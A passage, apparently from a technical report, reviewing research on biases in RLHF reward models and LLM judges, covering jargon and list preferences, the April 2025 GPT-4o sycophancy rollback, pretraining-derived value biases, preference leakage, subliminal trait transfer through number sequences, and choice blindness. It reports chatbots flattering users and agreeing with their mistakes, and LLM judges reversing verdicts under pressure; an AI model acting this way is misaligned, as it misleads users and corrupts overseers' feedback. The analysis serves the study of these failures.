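The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. Although this imbalance is small, the reward models favored jargon much more than the people in the experiment did. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF can magnify small accidental imbalances in the data.

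This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Skywork combines several datasets, and some of its labels come from AI models, so the imbalance may not reflect human choices. Engineers also usually build a reward model from a pretrained LLM, which may bring its own biases. Adding examples in which the jargon-heavy, vague or padded answer lost brought the reward models closer to people, reducing average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% with almost no change on a general test of reward models. This shows that data can correct these biases, which gives the explanation some support but doesn't prove that data caused them.

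The reward models exaggerated only some biases. They favoured lists about as often as people did, and disagreed with people on only about 13% of the pairs involving lists. In the training data, when only one answer was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, so the reward models seem to have inherited a real preference. They favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people did, although they often disagreed with people about which ones. Adding corrective examples for flattery made that disagreement slightly worse, because the reward models had not been favouring flattery too often.

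### When training makes a chatbot more sycophantic

Training with a reward model that favors agreement may still reduce sycophancy, because the reward model also favors other qualities, such as truth. Suppose a user asks about a false belief they hold, and the reward model gives an answer 0.5 points for agreeing with the user and 1 point for being true. An agreeing answer then scores 0.5 less than a correction. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, training at a β of 4 reduces this to about 5%. The bias still does harm, since without it the rate would have fallen below 1%.

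On a harder question, raters often can't tell which answer is correct. Their choices depend less on truth, so the reward model gives perhaps 0.2 points for it. It still gives 0.5 points for agreement, because raters like flattery as much on hard questions as on easy ones. The agreeing answer now scores 0.3 points higher, and training raises agreement from 30% to 59%. This can happen even if the raters' mistakes about the truth are entirely random, because those mistakes reduce the reward for truth until the steady preference for agreement outweighs it.

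Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against corrections. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot of 2023, scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers with no internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model had also been trained partly on AI judgements, but only for harmlessness.

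Shapira and colleagues worked out what determines the direction of the change. They consider every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt, and convert the raters' choices into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(share choosing agreement / share choosing correction)

If the reward model fits the choices perfectly and training optimizes only weakly for its reward, sycophancy on a given prompt rises when the average log-odds is positive and falls when it is negative.

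The average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time (log-odds of +0.2). In the tenth pair, the agreeing answer endorses something dangerous, and 99% of raters reject it (log-odds of −4.6). The average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 4.6 = −0.28, so gentle training makes the chatbot agree less. With stronger training, at a β of 4, agreement instead rises from 30% to 46%, because the dangerous answers have almost disappeared while the mildly flattering ones continue to become more common relative to the corrections. An engineer who checked the chatbot early in training would see sycophancy falling and might reasonably stop worrying about it.

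Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's mistake than for correcting it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken opinion, such as a wrong answer that the user tentatively believes. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

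The next test used "best-of-N" selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A larger N led to more sycophancy on questions where agreement had scored higher, and to less on the others. This is good evidence for the last step of the inheritance argument, from reward model to behaviour, but not for the first step, because nobody measured the preferences of the raters whose feedback trained those reward models.

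Results from complete training runs are less consistent. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chatbot repeated users' mistakes less often. But during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, it repeated them more often, and its comments on an argument depended more on whether the user liked that argument. Some of the sycophancy predated reinforcement learning, so human preference labels can't have been the only cause.

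Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreement whenever the user is wrong. In the hard-question example, a penalty of 0.3 would return agreement to its original 30%. But the software has to detect both when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user, and an agent in training may learn to agree in ways the software doesn't detect.

They also suggest that their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI oversight, to avoid the raters' biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for sycophancy. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the flattering answer over the neutral one about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

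### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

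OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the example in which agreement and truth compete for points. An engineer can make a chatbot sycophantic by adding only a little credit for agreement if she also reduces the credit for whatever opposed it.

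OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was checking the model with the same kind of feedback that had helped train it. If users tend to reward agreement, a more sycophantic model will do well in such a trial.

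The episode does not prove that human feedback causes sycophancy, although it is often cited as proof. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This suggests a mistake in how OpenAI used the ratings, as well as a bias in the ratings themselves. Someone may like a flattering answer today and regret following its advice a month later, but the button records only the first reaction.

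### When a reward model reduces bias

Some biases are weaker in the reward model than in the raters who hold them. Suppose one rater in twenty mentally adds 2 points to any answer with emoji, while the other nineteen don't care. When only one of two equally good answers has emoji, that rater picks it 88% of the time and the others pick it 50% of the time. Overall, answers with emoji win 0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 51.9% of these comparisons, so the reward model adds only about 0.08 points for emoji. At a β of 4, the share of answers with emoji would rise from 30% to 37%.

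If the enthusiast were the only judge and scored every answer directly, the agent would receive the full 2 points, and at the same β it would put emoji in almost every answer. The reward model here reduces the rater's influence on the agent. If another rater in twenty disliked emoji just as strongly, the two would cancel out and the reward model would give emoji no points. In one case in Nazir and Banerjee's driving experiment, a reward model softened its raters' bias, contrary to their argument that reward models inevitably inherit it.

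Averaging ratings does not remove biases that the raters share. In simulations for *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), models fitted to human ratings were more robust to random errors than to systematic distortions. Raters who come from one hiring platform and follow the same instructions may well share biases, so recruiting more varied raters might help. Ratings in the Community Alignment dataset, which came from annotators in five countries, showed almost no overall preference for agreement, although the dataset's designers changed other things too.

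Averaging out annotators' biases also requires enough labels for each kind of prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models, which have a very large number of parameters, tend to memorise erroneous labels. It adds that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. If a dataset has only three labels about divorce law and two come from the annotator who likes emoji, the reward model may well learn to favour emoji in legal advice.

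Harder training can also bring back a bias that had been smoothed out. The formula depends on β multiplied by the reward, so 0.08 points at a β of 26 has about the same effect as 0.5 points at a β of 4. Emoji would then appear in 76% of answers, although nineteen out of twenty raters never cared about them. The effect of any real preference the reward model had learned would grow too, and a strong enough preference for plain text would keep the emoji out. If raters have no such preference, only the penalty for drifting from the base policy limits how far the bias can spread.

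## Does an LLM inherit biases from its own training data?

Nazir and Banerjee want to avoid the biases of human raters by asking an off-the-shelf LLM for feedback. But such an LLM has biases from the human data it was trained on, which usually includes human preference labels. If engineers build a reward model from the LLM, the reward model can inherit these biases even if people supplied every label used to train it.

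### Where an LLM judge gets its biases

Developers train an LLM in several stages, and each stage can add biases.

The longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. This teaches it what people write, which can differ from what is true. For example, people write about crashes far more often than about uneventful drives, so a model might overestimate the danger of an ordinary lane change.

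In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer a question instead of continuing the text. People wrote many of these answers, which reflect their habits of reasoning.

Preference tuning usually means RLHF, which brings problems of inherited and amplified bias. A chatbot that learned to flatter users may also favor flattery when it judges other answers. This may be one reason why LLM judges picked flattering answers more often than people did in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

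Developers also train models on text or ratings from other LLMs because these are cheap. This data can enter at any stage of training and can bring in the biases of a model that the developers have never used.

An engineer who replaces her crowd workers with a chatbot therefore still depends on crowd workers hired by another company. She doesn't know what instructions they received, and their influence on the chatbot is mixed with the influence of text from much of the internet.

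### Pretraining or instruction tuning?

Knowing which training stage a bias comes from is useful because engineers can repeat instruction tuning fairly cheaply but can rarely afford to repeat pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigated this for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One is the framing effect, where someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same.

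They measured each bias with pairs of prompts. In the test for anchoring, for example, one prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose. The other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%, and then asks the same question. If the model gives higher answers after seeing the irrelevant number, it gets a positive score, up to 1. A negative score means its answers moved in the opposite direction.

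An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that instruction tuning tends to strengthen these biases. The scores for two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, show why it is tempting to blame the instruction data:

| Bias | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after | T5 before tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing a certain outcome | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
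| Judging invalid arguments the same way | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Both models had little bias before tuning and much more afterwards. But their developers had also used different instruction data. OLMo learned from Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 from Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues therefore tuned each model three times on each dataset, using different random seeds, and checked which of the resulting models had similar biases.

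The models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are more like each other than like outsiders. The score was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. For the first two biases in the table, most versions of OLMo had a negative bias score and most versions of T5 had a positive one, whichever instruction dataset they were trained on.

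The researchers conclude that pretraining creates latent biases, which instruction tuning brings out. If so, a low bias score before tuning doesn't mean that a model is unbiased, because the model may not yet answer questions well enough for the bias to show.

This conclusion needs some caution. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so pretraining was the better predictor but left a great deal unexplained. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so some of the apparent effect of pretraining text may come from design. The researchers tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. Such light tuning would probably preserve more of the original model's biases. However, they found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned in full, so LoRA is probably not the whole explanation.

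Individual biases also varied between random seeds, and some were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. An engineer who measures a judge's biases should therefore measure them again after any retraining, even on the same data.

### Reward models start from an LLM too

Engineers turn a pretrained or instruction-tuned LLM into a reward model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score, then training the result on comparisons. The rest of the LLM starts this training with whatever it had already learned.

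In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the original LLM's values survives in the reward model. They took a question with no right answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply. A token is a word or part of a word, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. Scoring the whole list finds the token that the reward model scores highest, which a sample of replies might miss.

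Some of the same researchers earlier used this method to compare two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on a Google Gemma model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on a Meta Llama model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers used 10 leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary for every combination would have taken too long, so for the main comparison they scored words from lists compiled by psychologists. The lists included agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", which concern relationships.

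When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This rules out the possibility that each family just gives high scores to certain words, whatever the question. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. If the ranks followed bell curves, a randomly chosen result from the family with the stronger preference would rank higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

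Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller for the Llama-based models. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues also compared how probable 82 of the nouns were as replies from two LLMs, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Llama ranked agency words higher, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. As before, the pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The versions of the models that had only been pretrained differed in the same way, so the difference existed before instruction tuning or preference tuning.

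They also worked out which reward would turn one LLM into the other. Rearranging the previous section's formula for the trained probability of an answer, with β set to 1, gives

reward = ln(trained probability / base probability) + constant

This works for any two models if we treat one as the base and the other as its trained version. Suppose Gemma replies "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40% of the time. A reward that turned Gemma into Llama would have to give "Freedom" ln(0.40 / 0.10), or about 1.39 points.

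The log ratio alone can give a high score to a token that neither model is likely to write. For example, a nonsense token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama scores ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This gives "Freedom" a score of 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35 and the nonsense token a score of almost 0.

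They calculated this score for the real models on all 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share. "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "Love" scored −0.39, lower than every other token except a formatting symbol. They then compared each of seven Llama 3 models with each of three Gemma 2 models. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

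### Can human labels remove it?

The public reward models differ in their training data and methods as well as their base models. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings.

One pair learned from the Skywork dataset, which contains about 77,000 preferences. The gap between them was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model gradually raised its scores for words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages". But after about a third of the training, the two stopped moving closer, and a gap remained at the end. The researchers also varied the amount of data:

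| Base models | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained, though more data helped |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly gone |
| Qwen, compared with Llama or Gemma | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by other researchers | Over 630,000 | Still large |

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because those reward models were trained with a method designed to preserve the LLM's ability to write text, which may have preserved the LLM's preferences too. The result may therefore be better evidence about that method than about how much data is enough.

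Human labels probably correct these preferences slowly because most labels are unrelated to them. A comparison between two pieces of code or two recipes gives no information about love and freedom. A reward model can predict such choices equally well with or without a preference for communion, so training on these comparisons does little to change that preference.

Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so the raters can't have caused the difference between them. At least one of the models must depart from the raters' preferences, but nobody asked the raters about love and freedom, so the experiment can't show which. It also can't detect a bias that the base models share. If Llama and Gemma both overvalued flattery by the same amount, there would be no gap between their reward models at any stage of training. Even if a gap closes during training, both reward models may still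 differ from people's preferences.

Another limit is that most of the evidence concerns one-word replies, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in replies of a few tokens. The controlled training runs used LoRA and only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, though the public reward models went up to 27 billion. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with any of these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's longer answers is an inference. It is plausible, since a 2026 study they cite, by Murthy and colleagues, followed LLMs through RLHF and found that differences between base models narrowed but did not disappear.

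### Two sources that are hard to separate

A reward model fitted to human labels thus has two sources of bias, the people who gave the labels and the LLM it was built from. Suppose raters are indifferent between answers about love and answers about freedom, and a chatbot writes each half of the time. If the reward model scores answers about love 0.3 points higher because of its LLM, training at a β of 4 raises their share from 50% to 77%. Someone who looked only at the chatbot would probably attribute this bias to the raters.

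This can be worse if the chatbot comes from the same model family as the reward model. It may then write about love 70% of the time before training, and the same training would raise the share to 89%. The penalty for drifting from the base policy does little to prevent the increase, because the base policy has the same bias.

Human feedback is harder to compare with LLM feedback when it goes through a reward model built on an LLM, because the comparison is then between people's biases mixed with an LLM's and an LLM's alone. A simple check is to train reward models with different base models on the same labels. Where they disagree, the base model is a likely cause, though random variation in training can also produce differences. The problem doesn't arise when engineers train a small reward model from scratch, as they often do for robots and games.

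### Whose opinions do reward models reflect?

Comparing reward models with people can reveal biases that the models share, which can't be found by comparing the models with each other. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The surveys contained 493 questions on politics, science, personal relationships and other subjects, with results for 60 demographic groups.

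Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched the percentage of people in each group who chose each answer. She then ranked the groups from the best match to the worst.

The rankings were fairly similar across the seven reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strongest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matches. The overall match depended mainly on the reward model. In a second dataset, the similarity to all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

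This consistency could come from similar pretraining text or from similar raters. The results don't separate the two, because the reward models generally differ in both their base models and their preference data. One of the seven models, UltraRM, came from a project on AI feedback, so some of the preference data wasn't human.

The method may also explain part of the pattern. Suppose a question has two answers and a reward model scores them only 0.2 points apart, which converts to 55% and 45%. A group that splits 60 to 40 differs from the reward model by 5 percentage points, while a group that splits 95 to 5 differs by 40, even though the reward model and both groups favour the same answer. Reward models with small differences between their scores will look closer to divided groups than to united ones. This might be why groups with strong views matched poorly, so the poor match does not by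 itself show that the reward models oppose those views.

### How preferences pass from one model to another

LLMs can also come to share biases by training on each other's output. If GPT-4o writes the example answers used to train a new model and then judges that model, its verdict may be too generous because the new model has learned GPT-4o's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect, which is related to self-preference.

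GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a smaller "student" model was trained on each set of answers. The three LLMs then judged contests between the students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% when Gemini is, so that Gemini's student wins the other 60%. Each student's average win rate across the two judges is 50%. Each judge therefore gives its own student a win rate 20% above that average, and the leakage score is 20%.

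With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A second student model gave similar results. A judge can still be biased when the score is near zero, because two judges that favour the same style will agree about both students.

In further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the LLM that wrote the training answers:

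| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second row is a problem for engineers, who often don't know which models' output went into the ones they use.

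When asked to identify their students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, so they apparently did not favour their students by recognising them. But the answers did contain traces of their origin, because a small program trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. In a later test, another LLM rewrote the answers to remove their style, and the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

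Human verdicts support calling the judges' preference for their own students a bias, at least by the standard of those raters' preferences. The researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on contests that involved models trained on GPT-4's output. When GPT-4 disagreed with the humans, it more often erred in favour of its own students, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points. The comparison was needed because the judges could be applying consistent standards, and students trained on GPT-4o's answers may really be better at what GPT-4o values.

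The effect was much weaker when the LLM supplied feedback instead of text. The researchers trained students on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The leakage score was 5.2%. This is reassuring for RLAIF, but an engineer who uses the same LLM to train and test a chatbot should still expect somewhat inflated scores.

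### Traits that pass through numbers

Unlike preference leakage, where there is a visible style to copy, subliminal learning passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told an LLM that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any reply that contained something other than numbers and trained a second LLM on the rest. When they asked the second LLM for its favourite animal, it sometimes named cats.

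A filter for biased words can't catch this, so the result raised concern about training models on other models' output. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in about 9% of its replies before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of replies when the prompt began with the same standing instructions as in training, and in 13% without those instructions.

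Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving model chose cats far more often than control models did. The effect therefore seems real, and the disagreement is about how often it would occur in ordinary training.

In reinforcement learning, the agent normally receives only the judge's scores, not its text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether scores alone can pass on a judge's trait. A small LLM wrote lists of made-up syllables or numbers, and a judge that favoured a particular animal scored them. In 17 of 48 settings, the small LLM's own preference shifted towards the judge's animal, compared with a run in which the judge favoured a different one. The shifts were small and rarely changed which animal the small LLM named. Each score was the exact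 probability that the judge gave to the list, which contains more information than the verdict or mark out of ten that engineers usually ask for.

In these 48 settings, the judge and the agent came from the same base model. When Kim and Choi used a judge from a different family, or a larger one from the same family, they detected no transfer. The judge's preference still affected its scores, but it raised the scores of different lists. Rewarding those lists did not move the agent's preference in the same direction.

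## How do LLM judges' biases differ from those of human raters?

LLM judges pick up biases in training. The most direct way to test whether these are worse than human raters' biases is to give people and LLMs the same altered answers and see whose verdicts change. Few researchers have done this, and their procedures differ, which makes their results hard to compare.

### The same altered answers for people and LLMs

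In an early comparison, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested whether human and LLM judges overlooked misinformation, and whether signs of authority or attractive formatting swayed them (*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises the design). Fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and LLMs, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), so replacing the human raters with an LLM would not have removed either bias.

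Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, come closest to repeating the comparison with newer models. They took 4,500 questions with one answer each and made versions of the answers that kept the content but changed the wording or added a note, such as one saying that only 19% of previous reviewers had rated the answer highly. Seven LLM judges scored every version from 1 to 10. Separately, graduate students compared altered answers with the originals on a scale where 3 meant equal quality, judging 250 pairs for each kind of change.

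| What the added text said | Change in Llama 3.1 8B's average score | People's average rating of overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | −1.56 | 2.97 |
| The author belongs to a disliked group, such as extremists | −0.94 | 2.98 |
| The claims have no citations | −0.79 | 2.96 |
| No human has reviewed the answer | −0.57 | 2.99 |

All seven judges gave lower scores to answers with unfavourable changes, with average drops ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable changes had much less effect, though a note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered Llama's average score by almost half a point.

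Xu and colleagues conclude that LLM judges overreact to notes that people disregard. But the students had an easier task, because they saw the two answers together and could check that the text was the same, while the LLMs scored each answer separately. A person who saw only the version with the bad reviews might also have marked it down. That would have been reasonable, since other people's opinions are some evidence of quality.

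The flattery test by Bharadwaj and colleagues was a fairer comparison because people and LLMs chose between the same pairs. The LLM judges picked the flattering answer much more often than people did. Together, these results suggest that LLM judges share some human weaknesses and have others to a greater degree, but there are too few such tests to say which group is more biased overall.

The size of a bias also varies widely between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), scores for style bias, such as a preference for heavily formatted text, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

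LLM judges' length bias may have weakened. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released up to March 2026 and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between two answers (below 0.011 for every judge). However, they used only one prompt and compared naturally occurring answers, which differ in quality as well as length. A test that pads an answer without changing its content could still reveal a bias. *Judging the Judges* also reports that length bias differs between model families.

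### Would a judge notice a swapped choice?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) examines whether raters know what they chose. The method comes from a 2005 psychology experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures. People failed to notice 87% of the swaps, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

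Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each of them to choose between the chatbot answers in 20 pairs from hh-rlhf. After some choices, Wu showed participants one answer, told them they had selected it, and asked why. On four pairs per person, this was the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went unnoticed by this measure, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

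For example, one participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

Such clear cases were in the minority. Wu had LLMs sort the written reasons by which answer they described:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
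| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Participants who gave reasons for their original choice may have remembered it but not read the new page carefully. Others may have noticed the swap and decided not to mention it. Counting answers to a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

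The experiment suggests that many raters hold their preferences weakly, and that their written explanations are poor evidence of why they chose an answer. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is some evidence of instability. The result doesn't mean that 91% of human labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, and an ordinary RLHF project would already have recorded the rater's actual choice.

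### Social pressure on LLM judges

Wu then tested 15 LLMs on 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each LLM chose an answer and explained why. Wu calmly replied as if it had chosen the other answer, along the lines of "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the LLMs accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%.

In another condition, the message described the LLM's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the LLM should reconsider. The median LLM then changed its verdict 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers 13 LLMs, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two.) Most of these LLMs could evidently identify their earlier choice, so forgetting it doesn't explain the reversals. Changing a verdict is reasonable when two answers are close in quality, and some of the pairs probably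 were, but it's hard to believe that nine in ten were.

To find out how the LLMs detected the false attributions, Wu had them state their first choice without giving reasons. Four of the 15 LLMs then accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. One LLM accepted the false attribution less often, and six still detected nearly every one. Some LLMs therefore seem to rely on their own written reasons to work out what they chose, but this was not the general pattern.

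In ordinary RLAIF, nobody challenges the judge's verdicts, so the 91.4% figure doesn't translate directly into errors in the reward. It matters more when an engineer checks a judge by questioning its verdicts. If she asks, "Isn't answer B better?", the judge will probably agree, and she may mistake its agreement for confirmation.

### Why the two 91% figures can't be compared

Nobody put pressure on the people in the human experiment, so the closer LLM equivalent is the misattribution without pressure, which most of the LLMs rejected almost every time. It is a coincidence that people missed 91% of the swaps and LLMs gave in to pressure 91.4% of the time.

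Even that comparison is unfair to people. The LLMs still had their original verdict in the conversation, usually with their reasons, and the false message referred to the answers by letter. The people saw one unlabelled answer and had to rely on memory. The scoring also differed, because a participant who gave reasons for their original choice without mentioning the swap counted as having missed it, whereas an LLM failed only if it accepted the false attribution.

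If people were given their earlier notes and both labelled answers, they would presumably catch many more swaps. Removing the LLM's record of its choice from the conversation wouldn't match the human setup, because the LLM would then have no memory of the choice at all. The human experiment mostly measures memory and attention, while the LLM experiment mostly measures deference, so the two don't show which source gives more reliable feedback.

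### What bad labels do to a reward model

Wu's third experiment measured how much damage wrong labels do. He trained reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in hh-rlhf after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. He built one on DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion.

The "reward margin" is the average score of the preferred answers minus the average score of the rejected ones. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the DeBERTa model's margin, and reversing about 33% halved the Gemma model's. Accuracy, meaning how often a reward model scored the preferred answer higher, fell much less, by 2.5 percentage points with 20% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

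Noise shrinks the gap before it changes the order, as in the earlier example where it turned a 70–30 split into 62–38, so an engineer who looks only at accuracy can miss a good deal of noise. Still, the 4.5-point drop in accuracy is about a quarter of what the reward model had learned by this measure. Reversing half the labels, which leaves no information in them, lowered accuracy by only 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

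A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful either. If every gap between scores halved, an engineer could also halve the penalty for drifting from the base policy and get the same trained policy. More worryingly, the reward models' preferences changed too. As the share of reversed labels rose from 0% to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The reversals were random and favoured neither long nor short answers, so noise in the labels strengthened a bias in the reward model. Presumably length is easy to learn, and the signal from it remains when subtler signals have disappeared.

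Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu reports that LLMs were also most likely to accept a false attribution on close calls, although he measured closeness only by whether the LLM had agreed with the original human label.

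In a final test, the reward models picked the best of up to 64 chatbot answers, and a reward model trained on unaltered labels scored their picks. The model trained with half the labels reversed picked no better than random, but it gave its picks higher scores as the number of answers grew. An engineer watching its scores would have thought the selection was working.

### Position bias

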